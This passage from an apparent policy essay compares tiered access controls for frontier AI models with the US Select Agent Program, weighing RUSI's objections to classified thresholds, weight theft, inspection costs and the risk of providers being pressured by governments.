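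RUSI contrasts the classified threshold with the EU AI Act, which gives the AI Office powers to request information and evaluate models on a published legal basis. RUSI objects to criteria that outsiders can't see, not to government access itself.

### Where the comparison with germs breaks down

Labs store germs in freezers, but anyone who gets a model's weights can copy them over a network in minutes or hours. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, no inspector could have retrieved every copy. Inspections and inventories therefore help less after a theft of weights than after a theft of germs, so nearly all the protection has to come beforehand.

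Biology is starting to have a similar problem, because people can email a genetic sequence to a supplier and order the DNA. The United States is responding with checks at the step where a sequence is made into physical DNA. Under new NIH rules, listed by Harvard Medical School, federally funded scientists must by July 2027 buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Such checks might still catch a person who used a stolen model to design a virus, but they wouldn't catch someone who used it to break into a bank's computers, because that doesn't require ordering any materials.

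Frontier models also have far more legitimate users than anthrax does. The Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections for 230 organisations, or about 0.85 each. At that rate, an access program with 100,000 members would need about 85,000 inspections a year. The Select Agent Program's safety record wouldn't scale easily either. Assuming, for simplicity, that 230 organisations were registered every year from 2003 to 2024, they went about 5,000 organisation-years without a confirmed theft. At the usual 95% level, that record is still compatible with a rate as high as one theft every 1,700 organisation-years, or about 60 a year among 100,000 members.

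This is a strong argument against regulating every customer as strictly as an anthrax laboratory, but a weaker one against strict rules for deep access. Perhaps a few hundred groups in the world need a model with reduced safeguards or permission to change a model's internals, so the government could plausibly inspect them all.

People also disagree more about the danger of models than of pathogens. Officials review the select agent list at least every two years, but nobody seriously doubts that anthrax belongs on it. A model's danger depends on its safeguards, the tools it can use and the user's skill, and estimates of uplift are still very uncertain. Toh and Jain would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field, and purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. This is cautious, but one disputed rating could put a fairly ordinary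 model in the most restricted tier.

Finally, hazard rules can keep out critics. A provider that refuses access to protect trade secrets has to admit its own interest, whereas a refusal on safety grounds sounds like a public service. The evidence for a safety refusal may also be too dangerous to share, which makes the refusal hard to contest. The select agent rules offer some protection against this. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), which covers plant diseases, includes a procedure for administrative review. AI access programs would need at least a similar procedure.

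### Tighter tiers and the risk of capture

Toh and Jain argue for strict access tiers. Students could download small, limited models anonymously. Researchers and businesses would face more checks as capability rose, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, with a record of every use.

Toh and Jain would prefer national AI safety institutes to run the system rather than providers, with an international standards body publishing the criteria. They also want auditors and people who test models by attacking them to have structured access to both upper tiers, which would help safety researchers who fall outside the current hacking programs.

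RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but it worries about who sets them, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are excluded. Without a shared standard, each provider has to negotiate with the government alone. A company may give in to win contracts as a trusted partner or to avoid punishment. RUSI points out that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which left the company with little leverage to refuse a supposedly voluntary request. A common standard wouldn't remove that pressure, but providers could cite it when they resisted.

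Strict tiers might also protect less than they seem to. RUSI notes that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an attack on about 30 targets with a commercially available model and its own software. The group didn't need special access. Countries that can't rely on American models may turn to open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and no American access program can vet the people who download them.

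Better administration could partly address these objections. An independent body like the proposed Pathogen Data Board could publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and hear appeals from researchers whom a provider or government would rather exclude. Appeals would be difficult if the threshold stayed classified, because a refused applicant couldn't argue that a model fell below it.
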